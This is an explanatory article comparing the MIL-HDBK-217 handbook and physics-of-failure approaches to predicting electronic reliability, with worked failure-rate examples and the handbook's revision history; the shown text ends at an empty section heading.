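# Physics of failure and empirical handbooks in reliability prediction

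## Failure rates, failure mechanisms and two ways to predict reliability

Reliability prediction means estimating, before a product enters service, how often it will fail. Engineers do this in two main ways. Handbook methods start from the average failure rates of earlier parts of the same type and adjust them for the conditions the new product will meet. The best-known source of these rates is MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook that dates from the early 1960s and was last revised in 1995. Physics-of-failure methods start from the processes that make a part fail, such as corrosion or metal fatigue, and calculate how long a given part will withstand them under given loads.

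### Why engineers predict failures in advance

The practice grew out of the electronics of the Second World War, which used vacuum tubes to amplify and switch signals before the transistor existed. Tubes failed more often than any other component. Henney (1956), in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*, a US Air Force-funded guide for designers, collected figures from the war and the years after it. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from the electronics on its bombers. The Navy had to keep nine tubes in the supply pipeline for every tube in use. A Defense Department study group that met from 1950 to 1952 found that radar equipment had problems 84% of the time and that repairers replaced five tubes for every one component of any other kind.

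Factory inspection did not solve this problem. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability is a new science*, military suppliers already used statistical quality control widely, but parts that had passed it still failed at very different ages under the same conditions. Inspection can establish that a part meets its specification when it leaves the factory, but not how long it will continue to meet it.

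The number of parts made things worse. Suppose a piece of equipment stops working when any one of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently. Its chance of surviving a mission is then the product of the parts' chances:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

This rule came out of work on the German V-1 missile, according to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), and is often named after the engineer Robert Lusser. Equipment made of 100 parts that each have a 99% chance of surviving has less than a 37% chance of surviving itself. For equipment with 400 parts to have an 80% chance, each part can have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing. Henney reports that by 1953 the aiming equipment for antiaircraft guns used 20,000 electronic parts.

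The study groups of the 1950s wanted the armed services to write numerical reliability requirements. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, trace reliability prediction to these requirements, because someone then had to estimate, before the equipment existed, whether a design would meet the required figure. Predictions soon had other uses. McGowen (1975), in *A Comparative Analysis of Reliability Prediction Techniques*, written for the US Army, lists choosing between rival designs, finding the parts that contribute most to failure, and moving money away from parts of a project that will meet their target anyway. McGowen also notes that a prediction does little for reliability unless people base decisions on it.

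### What counts as a failure, and how often

Reliability is the probability that an item will do its intended job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Li and colleagues take this definition from the 1957 report of AGREE, the Pentagon's advisory group on electronic equipment. A reliability of 99% is meaningful only if the time and conditions are given. The figure also depends on what the item was supposed to do, since the Department of Defense defines a failure as any event or state in which an item does not perform as previously specified.

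A failure mode is the observable form a failure takes, such as a short circuit, an open circuit or a fracture. A failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or other process that produces it. In electromigration, for example, current and heat gradually move the metal in a chip's thin conductors until one breaks, and the resulting failure mode is an open circuit. A repairer can detect the mode with a meter, but finding the mechanism may take a microscope or a chemical analysis, and most repair records don't include that level of investigation. Some records also list parts that had not failed. Henney reports that when Cornell University tested about 100,000 tubes rejected by military users and equipment makers, about 30% had no defect under the military specifications.

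The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that an item still working will fail in the next moment. It is h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where R(t) is the fraction of items still working at age t and f(t) is the fraction of the original population failing per unit of time at that age. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, explains how to estimate the failure rate from records. For example, the hourly rate for the thirteenth month is the number of units that fail during that month, divided by the number still working at its start and then by the 720 hours in the month. The failure rate may rise, fall or stay the same as the population ages.

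The Department of Defense defines failure rate more coarsely, as the total number of failures in a population divided by the total hours, miles or rounds fired that the population has accumulated. This is an average over every age in the sample, so it equals the hazard rate at each age only if the hazard rate is constant. Engineers have argued for decades about whether it is constant.

Good electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers measure their failure rates in FIT. One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours, where a device-hour is one device running for one hour. When the failure rate is constant, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is its inverse, so 100 FIT corresponds to an MTBF of 10 million hours. Strictly, MTBF applies only to repairable items, and the term for parts that are discarded when they fail is mean time to failure, but engineers use MTBF for both.

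### The exponential and Weibull laws

If the failure rate has the same value λ at every age, the surviving population shrinks by the same proportion every hour. The fraction still working at time t is then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

This is the exponential law. Under it, a part that has run for five years is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. Setting t equal to the MTBF, which is 1/λ, gives R = exp(−1), or 0.368. Only 37% of items survive to the MTBF, which often surprises people, and half have failed by 0.69 of it. Reliabilityweb's *MTBF*, a paper on how industry misreads the term, gives the example of a capacitor with an MTBF of 100 hours, which has a 37% chance of running for 100 hours and only a 90% chance of running for 10.

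MTBF is usually estimated by dividing total running time by the number of failures. A manufacturer who runs 1,000 disk drives or power supplies for 1,000 hours each and sees one failure can quote an MTBF of a million hours, or 114 years, even though no unit in the test has run for more than six weeks. The figure can be used to forecast failures across a fleet. If 1,000 such units run all year and the failure rate stays the same as in the test, about nine should fail. The figure does not predict how long a single unit will last, because the units could all wear out at ten years without the test showing any sign of it.

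The Weibull law adds one parameter to deal with ageing:

R(t) = exp(−(t/α)^γ)

Here α is the characteristic life, the age by which 63% of items have failed, and γ is the shape parameter. The failure rate is proportional to t to the power γ − 1. If γ is below 1, the rate falls with age, as when weak units fail early and leave the stronger ones. If γ equals 1, the rate is constant and the Weibull law reduces to the exponential. If γ is above 1, the rate rises, as in wear-out. Many products seem to go through these three phases in turn, and engineers call the plot of their failure rate against age the bathtub curve.

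NIST gives an example of car fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% fail within five years. A constant failure rate with the same mean life, about 7,200 hours, raises that figure to 43%. The proportional difference is much larger in the first year, when the constant rate predicts that 10% of the pumps will fail and the Weibull distribution predicts 3%. Anyone setting a one-year warranty on the pumps would want to know which distribution they follow, and the mean life alone is not enough to determine that.

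### Temperature and activation energy

Many failure mechanisms are chemical reactions, or slow movements of atoms through a solid, and heat speeds them up. The usual model is the Arrhenius equation, which chemists devised for reaction rates and which, Li and colleagues report, engineers at Bell Laboratories found in 1961 to work for the lifetimes of semiconductor devices. It makes the speed of the process proportional to

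exp(−E/kT)

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy. One can picture E as the height of a barrier that atoms must get over before a step of the process can happen. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier of 1 electronvolt is nearly forty times that. Very few atoms have enough energy to cross, and a modest rise in temperature multiplies their number.

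The activation energy depends on the mechanism and the materials. NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 up to 1.5 electronvolts, which sounds narrow until it goes into an exponential. The acceleration factor between a cooler temperature T₁ and a hotter one T₂, meaning the number of hours of life at T₁ that one hour at T₂ stands for, is

exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Between 25 °C and 125 °C, the Arrhenius acceleration factor is 133 if the activation energy E is 0.5 eV and 17,597 if it is 1.0 eV. An engineer who assumes the wrong mechanism, and so the wrong activation energy, can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The equation does not cover metal fatigue, which depends mainly on how often and how far the load or temperature swings, and needs a different model.

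### What a test without failures can prove

The obvious alternative to prediction is to build some units and test them. With a good part the trouble is that nothing fails, and hours divided by zero failures is no estimate at all. A failure-free test does still set an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the units run for T device-hours in total and the true rate is a constant λ. The chance of seeing no failures is then exp(−λT), which gets smaller as λ gets larger. Now find the rate at which a clean test would have been improbable, with a chance of only 1 − C:

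exp(−λT) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C)/T

At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have been above C, so the tester can claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than this limit. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so the limit is about 3/T. In NIST's example, a system that runs for 800 hours without failing has an MTBF of at least 267 hours, a third of the test time, at 95% confidence.

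To show in this way that a failure rate is below 1 FIT, a manufacturer needs three billion failure-free device-hours, or 100,000 units running for nearly three and a half years. According to NIST, memory chips in normal use fail at a rate of a few parts per million per thousand hours, or a few FIT, so any affordable test will produce few or no failures. The limit is also valid only if the failure rate is constant. Testing more units for fewer hours each can give the same T, but it doesn't show what happens as units age. A test without failures also doesn't identify a failure mechanism that the designer could fix.

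### One capacitor, predicted twice

An engineer therefore can't get the failure rate of a good new part from a short test of that part under normal conditions. The handbook method instead estimates it from other people's records of failures in similar parts, and the engineer doesn't need to know what goes wrong inside the part. ReliaSoft's *MIL 217 Bellcore Telcordia and Other Reliability Prediction Methods for Electronic Products* applies MIL-HDBK-217 to a small commercial ceramic capacitor. The engineer looks up the base failure rate for that type of part, then multiplies it by factors for capacitance, quality grade, voltage (here 80% of the rated value), temperature (30 °C) and surroundings ("ground benign", roughly a sheltered indoor site). The result is 0.0217 failures per million hours, or about 22 FIT. This is an MTBF of 46 million hours (more than 5,000 years), which means that about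 two capacitors in a thousand should fail in ten years of continuous use.

A physics-of-failure engineer starts with the failure mechanism. In a ceramic capacitor, for example, the insulation between the plates can slowly break down under voltage until it shorts. NIST gives a rule for capacitors in which life falls as a power of the voltage. The engineer tests samples well above their normal voltage, records when each one fails, fits the exponent, adds an Arrhenius term for temperature and extrapolates to the service voltage. If the exponent were 3, a capacitor at 80% of its rated voltage would last about twice as long as one at the full rating. Cracking caused by bending the circuit board is a different mechanism and needs a different model with different inputs. The result is a distribution of failure ages for each mechanism in that particular capacitor on that particular board. The failure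 rate may well rise with age, which a single number from a handbook cannot represent.

The two methods overlap. MIL-HDBK-217 uses the Arrhenius form in some of its temperature factors, and the exponents and activation energies in physical models mostly come from fitting curves to test results. But a handbook prediction assumes that the new capacitor and its use resemble those in the old records, while a physical prediction assumes that the engineer has identified the mechanism that will cause the part to fail and has the right constants for it. Peter and colleagues date the split to around 1962, when the first symposium on physics of failure met. From then on, one group of engineers specified and predicted reliability while another studied why things broke, and the two groups had less to do with each other than one might expect.

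Learned systems, such as neural networks, get their behaviour from training on data instead of having a designer specify it. Before relying on such a system, users would also like to know how often it will fail. Could anyone predict that from a record of past failures, as a handbook does, from a model of the mechanisms inside the system, or from neither?

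## How a handbook turns a parts list into a failure rate

A MIL-HDBK-217 prediction converts a list of parts into a single failure rate for the whole equipment, in failures per million hours. The last edition, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991, amended in 1992 and 1995), contains two procedures. Parts count needs only the quantity of each type of part, its quality grade and the environment where the equipment will operate, so it suits bids and early designs. Parts stress also needs the temperature, voltage and power of every part, which nobody knows until most of the circuit exists. The Department expects parts count to give the higher failure rate in most cases.

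### Parts count on a small board

The parts-count formula is a weighted sum over the types of part:

λ(equipment) = N₁λ₁π₁ + N₂λ₂π₂ + … + Nₙλₙπₙ

Here N is the number of parts of one type, λ is the generic failure rate of that type in the chosen environment, and π is a multiplier for quality. The handbook uses π for all its multipliers. The Department calculated the generic rates by running its detailed part models with a default value for every input. The example below repeats this calculation by hand, with base rates and multipliers from the handbook's tables.

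The board sits in an equipment rack, an environment the handbook calls "ground fixed". It has four logic chips of 250 gates each, ten switching diodes, eight half-watt transistors that amplify signals, and 140 metal-lined holes with machine-soldered leads. The silicon runs at 50 °C, and the diodes and transistors work at half their rated voltage.

| Part | Quantity | Generic rate (failures per million hours) | Quality factor | Contribution |
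|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chip | 4 | 0.0278 | 2.0 | 0.222 |
| Switching diode | 10 | 0.0025 | 2.4 | 0.060 |
| Transistor | 8 | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 0.035 |
| Bare board with 140 soldered holes | 1 | 0.0048 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Whole board | | | | 0.322 |

The total is 322 FIT, or an MTBF of 3.1 million hours (about 350 years). The four logic chips contribute more than two-thirds of the total failure rate. The rate for each chip has two parts, one for the silicon and one for the package. The silicon starts at 0.020 for its 250 gates, and a temperature factor of 0.29 reduces that to 0.0058. The 24-pin package starts at 0.011, and the factor for a ground-fixed environment doubles that to 0.022.

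The quality factor of 2.0 applies to chips that fully meet a US military test standard. For commercial chips, or chips with unknown testing, the factor is 10. Using 10 in the table raises the board's predicted failure rate to 1.21, nearly four times as high, with no change to the circuit.

Between those two cases, the engineer calculates the factor by dividing 87 by the chip's points and adding 2. Each group of factory tests earns a set number of points. A package of temperature cycling, spinning, electrical, seal and visual tests earns 50. Burn-in, which means running the chips hot before shipment so that weak ones fail in the factory, earns 30. A chip that goes through both has 80 points and a factor of 3.1.

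A real board would also have resistors, capacitors and a connector, and each would add a line to the table. In a checklist for reviewers, the Department warns that many predictions omit parts and are therefore too optimistic. The handbook itself assigns a failure rate of zero to the wire between connectors.

### Why the rates add

The rates add because the parts' chances of survival multiply. If each part has a constant failure rate, which is itself a disputed assumption, then for two parts

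exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)

and the pair behaves like a single part with the rate λ₁ + λ₂. The same step works for any number of parts.

The calculation keeps the product rule's two assumptions, that parts fail independently and that the equipment fails when any part does. The first is false when a power surge or a blocked fan damages several parts together. The second makes the prediction too pessimistic for a board on which some parts, such as an indicator lamp, hardly matter. Engineers have to combine the part rates differently for equipment with backup units, and the Department refers them to a separate standard, MIL-STD-756.

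### One transistor by parts stress

In parts stress, the engineer calculates a separate rate for each part from its own operating conditions. For a low-frequency bipolar transistor, a common type that uses a small current to control a larger one, the formula is

λ = λ(base) × π(temperature) × π(application) × π(power) × π(voltage) × π(quality) × π(environment)

The Department works through an example with two transistors in one package, in a sheltered part of a ship. The base rate is 0.00074 failures per million hours. These are the factors for the first transistor, with the range each can take.

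| Factor | Condition in the example | Value | Range in the handbook | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 62 °C inside the transistor | 2.2 | 1.0 to 11 | 11 |
| Application | Amplifying | 1.5 | 0.70 to 1.5 | 2 |
| Power rating | 0.35 watts | 0.68 | 0.43 to 10 | 23 |
| Voltage | 50% of the rated value | 0.21 | 0.11 to 1.0 | 9 |
| Quality | Lowest of three military grades | 2.4 | 0.70 to 8.0 | 11 |
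| Environment | Sheltered, on a ship | 9.0 | 0.50 to 320 | 640 |

Multiplying them gives 0.0075 failures per million hours. The second transistor runs at a lower voltage and has a rate of 0.0038, so the two add up to 0.011 for the package, or 11 FIT.

Environment affects the predicted failure rate most. Its factor ranges from 0.5 for a satellite in orbit to 43 for an unoccupied bay in a fighter aircraft, leaving aside the highest value, 320, which is for electronics inside a shell fired from a cannon and which few engineers will need. Moving the transistor from the ship to a controlled indoor room would cut its predicted rate by a factor of nine, whereas cooling it from 62 °C to 25 °C would cut it by a factor of 2.2. Designers usually can't choose the environment, but voltage is easier to change. Running this transistor at its full rated voltage would make its predicted rate almost five times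 as high.

How much temperature affects the failure rate depends on the part, although the Department's checklist for reviewers calls temperature "the biggest driver of part failure rates". For one type of gallium arsenide microwave transistor, the temperature factor rises from 1 at 25 °C to 150 at 175 °C. For the logic chips on the example board, the temperature factor applies only to the silicon and not the package, so doubling it would raise a chip's rate by only 21%.

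The slope of the bipolar transistor's temperature factor corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.18 electronvolts, below the range of roughly 0.3 to 1.5 that NIST gives as typical for failure mechanisms. The value is possibly low because the factor describes a mixture of failures, many of which had little to do with heat.

### Where the factors come from

The base rates and multipliers are mostly statistical summaries of old records. Peter and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Analysts collect failure rates from equipment in service, and some from tests, along with whatever the records show about each part's type, package, factory testing, temperature and electrical load. They check how strongly the failure rate correlates with each variable. Then they run a stepwise regression, which builds an equation by adding or dropping variables according to how much they improve the fit.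 This kind of regression fits sums, but it can also produce multipliers, because taking logarithms turns a product of factors into a sum.

Many of the records are incomplete. A repair log may identify the transistor and the radar it came from but not its quality grade. Because data are scarce, the analysts may keep such entries in a separate "missing" category and fit a coefficient for it as if it were another grade. This coefficient also provides a rough check on the data. Parts of unknown grade are presumably a mixture of good and bad, so their coefficient should fall among those of the known grades. Peter and colleagues explain that if it falls well outside them, there are too few data to determine that factor and the analysts need more.

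Even a complete record can be misleading. When a technician replaces a blown fuse, the fuse has usually done its job, because a fault elsewhere overloaded the circuit. The Department found very little correlation between fuse replacements and fuse failures, so it based its fuse model on laboratory life tests instead. For lasers, it had too little data to model individual parts, so it modelled whole functions, such as the pump that supplies the laser's energy.

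Peter and colleagues point out that MIL-HDBK-217F doesn't identify the sources of uncertainty in its results or attach confidence levels to them. Even a test without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the engineer with the example board has only the figure of 0.322 and can't tell from it how many failures the underlying records contained.

### More factors than anyone could measure

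Codier, an early critic of the handbook, argued in 1969 that there was no feasible way to evaluate the constants each update introduced, and that the accuracy of a prediction depended more on these constants than on how reliable the design was (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018, *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*). Pandian and colleagues say Codier was criticizing revision B, but Peter and colleagues date that revision to 1973, so Codier may have been writing about a draft or an earlier edition.

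Some arithmetic on the transistor model supports the complaint. The model has 14 environments, five quality grades and two applications, which makes 140 combinations before temperature, voltage and power are considered. The transistors on the example board have a generic failure rate of about 1.8 FIT. At that rate, it would take more than five billion device-hours to see ten failures in one combination.

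The analysts avoid estimating 140 separate rates by assuming that the factors multiply, which leaves only 21 multipliers to estimate. They can then estimate the effect of use in a fighter aircraft from one set of parts and the effect of poor quality from another. But for a combination with few or no records, such as low-grade transistors in fighters, the accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the factors really do multiply.

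There are physical reasons to doubt that the factors should be multiplied. Multiplying them means that moving a part from an office to a truck raises its failure rate by the same proportion whether the part is hot or cold, lightly loaded or close to its limit. Pandian and colleagues object that the model treats the stresses as independent. They are broadly right, since nothing in the failure-rate formula lets heat make a part more sensitive to vibration, or the reverse. But they go too far in saying that the model gives the power a device dissipates no bearing on its temperature, because the handbook's formula for the temperature inside a chip or transistor includes that power.

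### What "ground fixed" stands for

The environment factor has the widest range and the loosest definition of any factor in the transistor model. The Department describes the "ground fixed" environment as moderately controlled conditions, such as permanent racks with adequate cooling air, possibly in unheated buildings. Its examples are air traffic control radar and communications facilities. A board in a heated telephone exchange can therefore get the same factor as one in a freezing radar hut. The engineer doesn't enter the humidity, the frequency and strength of the vibration, or how often the equipment warms up and cools down. Pandian and colleagues call it irrational to combine thermal cycling, bending and vibration into one number, because many studies have found that these changing loads cause failures.

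The 1995 amendments make an exception for surface-mount parts, which are soldered flat onto the board. Their joints crack from fatigue when part and board expand by different amounts, so the engineer enters how often the temperature cycles, how far it swings and how much each material expands. In the worked example, the joints of a large plastic chip carrier on a ground-fixed board last an average of 18,893 cycles, or about 630,000 hours. The Department converts this into an average of 0.4 failures per million hours over a 20-year life. The solder under one large part would thus add more to the prediction than everything on the example board combined, and a parts list with a generic environment factor would not show it.

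### The handbook's own limits

The Department warns that a prediction "should never be assumed to represent the expected field reliability". The models give point estimates that are valid for the devices and conditions that supplied the data, and the Department calls extrapolation beyond the tabulated temperatures and stresses "completely invalid". Gradual changes in technology may be manageable, but revolutionary ones "may defy analysis". Predictions have been closer to actual results for equipment on the ground than for equipment in aircraft, because conditions on the ground vary less from one system to another. Failure rates in service also depend on operators, maintenance and what the user counts as a failure.

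The last limitation on the list is the Department's warning that people who see the prediction only as a number that has to beat a target can usually find a way to beat it without any effect on the equipment. If the engineer describes the example board's rack as "ground benign" and changes nothing else, the predicted failure rate drops by two-thirds, from 0.322 to 0.109 per million hours.

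## MIL-HDBK-217 from its origins to the 1995 freeze and after

The US armed services wanted a common prediction handbook so that they could compare one supplier's figures with another's. According to an article in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, if each supplier made predictions from its own data, a buyer could hardly check them against a requirement or use them to choose between rival designs. If one company predicted an MTBF of 300 hours for its radar and another predicted 200, the first radar might be better, or its maker might just have assumed lower failure rates.

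### From one company's models to a contract requirement

RCA, a major American maker of vacuum tubes, published the first set of prediction models in November 1956, in report TR-1100. The Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, followed with its *Reliability Notebook* in October 1959, and the first edition of MIL-HDBK-217 came out in 1961. Accounts differ on who wrote it. NSWC Crane's *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision Status* (2008), slides from the Navy centre that has maintained the handbook since 2001, names the Rome laboratory as the developer. Peter and colleagues trace the drafting to research on tubes that the Navy paid Bell Labs to do in the 1950s.

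Revision A, in 1965, used a single failure rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for all integrated circuits, regardless of maker, materials or environment. In the last edition, each logic chip on the example board has a rate of 0.056, about a seventh of that. Electronics Cooling takes the single rate as a sign that standardization mattered more than accuracy. That is probably fair, although chips were so new in 1965 that analysts can't have had many failure records.

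Soon nearly all predictions came from the handbook. Peter and colleagues report that other sources of failure rates, such as independent experiments, gradually disappeared, partly because military contracts often cited the handbook and left contractors little freedom to use anything else. These contracts could also make later ones more likely to cite the handbook. A contractor that couldn't use its own test results in a prediction had less reason to pay for more tests, which left fewer independent figures to use instead.

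The requirement also affected designs. According to Electronics Cooling, military planning documents that used the handbook's approach led designers to limit the temperature inside the chips to 60 °C for the F-22 fighter and 65 °C for the Army's Comanche helicopter. To stay under the limit, the Comanche's designers at one time had to cool the area where the circuit cards were mounted to as low as −40 °C, even though engineers knew that the resulting temperature swings would leave standing water and cause failures. The programmes later made slight changes but couldn't recover the lost time.

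### Why revision B left out the physical models

The Rome laboratory sponsored the first symposium on physics of failure in 1962, with the IIT Research Institute, and later took charge of revision B of the handbook. Some engineers pushed for new models based on physical causes. According to Peter and colleagues, opponents dismissed these models as too complex and unrealistic, and the revision did not include them. The Air Force instead took models from RCA and Boeing and simplified them to fit the exponential law.

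Peter and colleagues call the rejection poor engineering practice, because nobody had fully evaluated the physical models first. But the complaint about complexity had some merit. In the late 1980s, analysts tried to improve the handbook's models for large chips, which used gate or transistor counts to measure complexity. As those counts grew too large to be useful, newer models required the density of defects in the silicon and the share of good chips in each batch. Manufacturers treated both figures as business secrets, so the new models couldn't go into a public handbook that any contractor had to be able to use. Physical models faced the same difficulty. Peter and colleagues say the handbook never included one, though the solder-fatigue model in the 1995 amendments comes close.

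### Revisions A to F

| Edition | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 1961 | Common method for military electronics |
| A | December 1965 | One failure rate for all integrated circuits |
| B | July 1973 | Rates adjusted by multipliers; models simplified to a constant failure rate |
| C | 9 April 1979 | Partial repair of the memory-chip models, with changes for other parts |
| D | 15 January 1982 | Same format, now 518 pages |
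| E | 27 October 1986 | Same format |
| F | 2 December 1991 | Replaced revision E and its 1990 notice |
| F, Notice 1 | 10 July 1992 | 37 pages of amendments |
| F, Notice 2 | 28 February 1995 | New and updated part models; guidance only |

New chips forced some of these revisions. For example, revision C came after engineers applied revision B's memory model to much larger chips and calculated an MTBF of 13 seconds.

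The exact dates from 1979 onwards come from a standards catalogue's list of the issues of *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*. A table of revisions by Peter and colleagues dates E to October 1987 and F to December 1995. The date for F seems to combine the month of that revision with the year of its last notice. The handbook's own cover is still dated 2 December 1991, even in copies that include Notice 2. The date of revision B is less certain. Peter and colleagues give July 1973, but the catalogue lists an issue from December 1971, with no description, and then nothing until 1978.

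### The 1994 reform and the bans that followed

On 29 June 1994 the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, ordered a reform of military specifications and standards. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Performance Specification Guide* (1995), the Department of Defense was to rely more on commercial requirements, and to prefer specifications that stated the performance it needed over ones that fixed a product's details. Peter and colleagues report that the reformers identified MIL-HDBK-217 as the only standard needing priority action, because it was a barrier to commercial processes and raised costs.

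The handbook's quality factor for chips was one such barrier. It required a supplier who chose commercial chips over fully military-tested ones to report a failure rate five times as high for each chip, even if the commercial chips were no worse.

Bechtold (2008), a Boeing reliability engineer, reports in *Revamping MIL-HDBK-217* that the Department stopped updating the handbook after Perry's memorandum and looked to industry for new methods. Notice 2 still appeared eight months after the memorandum, with results from a study that had just finished. The notice of change to *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* lists revised resistor and capacitor models, updated rates for connectors, relays and circuit boards, and a new model for surface-mount solder joints. The Department also made the handbook for guidance only, and if a contract cited it as a requirement, "the contractor does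 not have to comply". This withdrew the legal backing that had helped drive out other sources of failure rates. The Department has not revised the models since.

Gilbert Decker, the assistant secretary in charge of US Army research and purchasing, went further and barred the handbook from the Army's requests for proposals. The reason, which McLeish quotes in *Enhancing MIL-HDBK-217 Reliability Predictions with Physics of Failure Methods*, was that the handbook had been "shown to be unreliable" and could lead to "erroneous and misleading" predictions. Under his policy, according to PCB007 Magazine (2018), the Army would instead give contractors a numerical reliability requirement with its allowable uncertainty, a definition of failure and the conditions the equipment would meet over its life. Contractors could then choose how to show that their designs met the requirement.

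PCB007 Magazine dates this policy to 1995. General Motors adopted it in a 1996 document that refers to the Army's "policy revisions of Feb. 15, 1996". The 1996 date is better supported for the version General Motors adopted, because the document was written that year and gives an exact day. Since it refers to "revisions", an earlier version could have existed in 1995. General Motors told its engineers not to use MIL-HDBK-217 or any similar method, including SAE PREL, the car industry's own adaptation. The Army repeated its ban in its 2011 purchasing regulation and extended it to any derivative of the handbook.

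### Who still used it

In 2004 the Defense Standardization Program Office, which manages military standards, asked NSWC Crane whether it was feasible to standardize reliability predictions for off-the-shelf electronic modules. NSWC Crane surveyed 1,900 items on the market and found no reported MTBF for 522 of them. Another 941 had an MTBF but no traceable source for it. The remaining 437, or 23%, had a traceable MTBF.

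Bechtold reports that 167 of those 437 (38%) had predictions made with MIL-HDBK-217, and calls the handbook the most common method in industry. The survey is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 167 is only 9% of all the items, and nobody could trace 941 of the figures to a source.

Many of the predictions also departed from the printed handbook because, according to Bechtold, most companies had developed their own adjustment factors. Two products could therefore both have an MTBF "per MIL-HDBK-217" and still not be comparable, which was the problem the services had created the handbook to prevent. An industry group that Bechtold chaired tried to agree on common adjustments and proposed cutting the quality factor for commercial chips from 10 to 1. On the example board with commercial chips, this change alone would lower the predicted failure rate from 1.21 to 0.21 failures per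 million hours.

A second survey, by NSWC Crane in 2008, asked people about their practice and got a much higher figure. Peter and colleagues report that 80% of respondents still used MIL-HDBK-217. NSWC Crane's slides from October 2008 describe a questionnaire meant partly to recruit helpers for a new revision. It got 130 replies, with 45 offers to join the working group and 84 to review drafts. If the 80% comes from this questionnaire, the respondents may not have been typical, since most cared enough about the handbook to want to work on it. Even so, many engineers still relied on the handbook thirteen years after its last update.

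### Revision G

The Defense Standardization Program Office asked NSWC Crane for a revision G in September 2007, and work began that December. NSWC Crane argued that most users it had surveyed wanted a revision, and that an update would discourage people from making questionable changes of their own. The plan was to update the data for current parts and leave the models generally intact, so that the new handbook would "look and work as it does today". A parallel second phase would consider other approaches, including failure mechanisms. About twenty people came to the first meeting, in Indianapolis in May 2008, and the group included Boeing, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and several makers of prediction software.

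The working group finished revision G in May 2010. According to Bechtold, Kilgore and colleagues (2016) in *Integrated Reliability*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, government and industry reviewers were due to examine the draft together, but the Defense Standardization Program Office, which had ordered the revision, put its publication on hold. The draft was still on hold when they wrote, and they considered a renewed effort unlikely because the government had cut its research spending.

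PCB007 Magazine suggests reasons why no update has appeared since 1995. The Department has no good way to collect failure data across its programmes and little precise information about the conditions its equipment is exposed to. A fighter aircraft, for example, may sit in storage on land or at sea, stand by for days and then go through an hour of extreme stress. These problems make a good revision difficult, but they don't fully explain why the Department never published one, because the working group did complete a draft.

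### The panel's recommendation and the 2022 notice

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the handbook in a wider study of why so many defence systems proved unreliable. Its report, *Reliability Growth* (2015), recommends that military developers use modern methods of designing for reliability, particularly physics of failure. The recommendation says that MIL-HDBK-217 and its descendants have "grave deficiencies", and in the accompanying text the panel says it wants to exclude every version from further use. The panel accepted that the change would take time and require guidance, training and tools. It also acknowledged that physics of failure works only when engineers already understand the failure mechanisms or can work them out.

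The critique by Peter and colleagues is Appendix D of the same report, and people often cite the two together. The appendix is more sweeping. Peter and colleagues want the Department to cancel the handbook without replacing it with an updated one, and they want manufacturers to validate physical models for every major subsystem and critical component. All three worked at the Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering at the University of Maryland, which develops physics-of-failure methods and software, so they had a stake in the alternative, though that doesn't make their criticisms wrong.

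The panel relied on the appendix for its critique, and Michael Pecht, who co-wrote the appendix, was also a panel member, as the author list of *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) shows. The panel therefore did not reach its view independently. The recommendation is still the whole panel's, but the call for outright cancellation comes from the appendix.

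Cancelling MIL-HDBK-217 might not have ended its use. The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-785B, its standard for running a reliability programme, in 1998, but the National Research Council notes that industry kept following it.

In the end the Department kept the handbook. On 2 June 2022 it issued a one-page validation notice for *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, which left revision F current and added no new failure rates. In June 2026 a standards catalogue still listed the handbook as active, with no later revision. Engineers who use it today therefore work with part models from 1995 or earlier.

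In a 2013 study quoted by Peter and colleagues, Army analysts examined why the handbook was still in use. They found that developers knew it well and could apply it to any system without further analysis or special expertise. Contracts also contributed, because many no longer required MIL-HDBK-217 but specified no alternative.

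## The constant failure rate and the bathtub curve

Every part model in MIL-HDBK-217 gives a single failure rate that applies at any age. Even the 1995 solder-joint model gives an average. Peter and colleagues put this first among the handbook's faults, and call every method that assumes a constant rate "fundamentally flawed". The assumption is more defensible than they suggest, but only for some of the products the handbook covers.

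### What a constant rate implies

If the failure rate is constant, a working part of any age is as good as a new one, and replacing it before it fails wastes money. An engineer can also add up the parts' failure rates without knowing their ages.

These simplifications can cause large errors for parts that wear out. For a part with a mean life of 10,000 hours, the table compares the exponential law with a Weibull law of shape 3, whose characteristic life must be 11,198 hours to give the same mean.

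| Age (hours) | Failed by this age, exponential law | Failed by this age, Weibull law of shape 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 51% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 99.7% |

The constant rate predicts too many early failures, as it did for NIST's fuel pumps, here by a factor of more than 100. For old parts, it predicts too few. A part that has survived 10,000 hours has a 21% chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours under the Weibull law, but the exponential law still gives 9.5%.

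### Where the assumption came from

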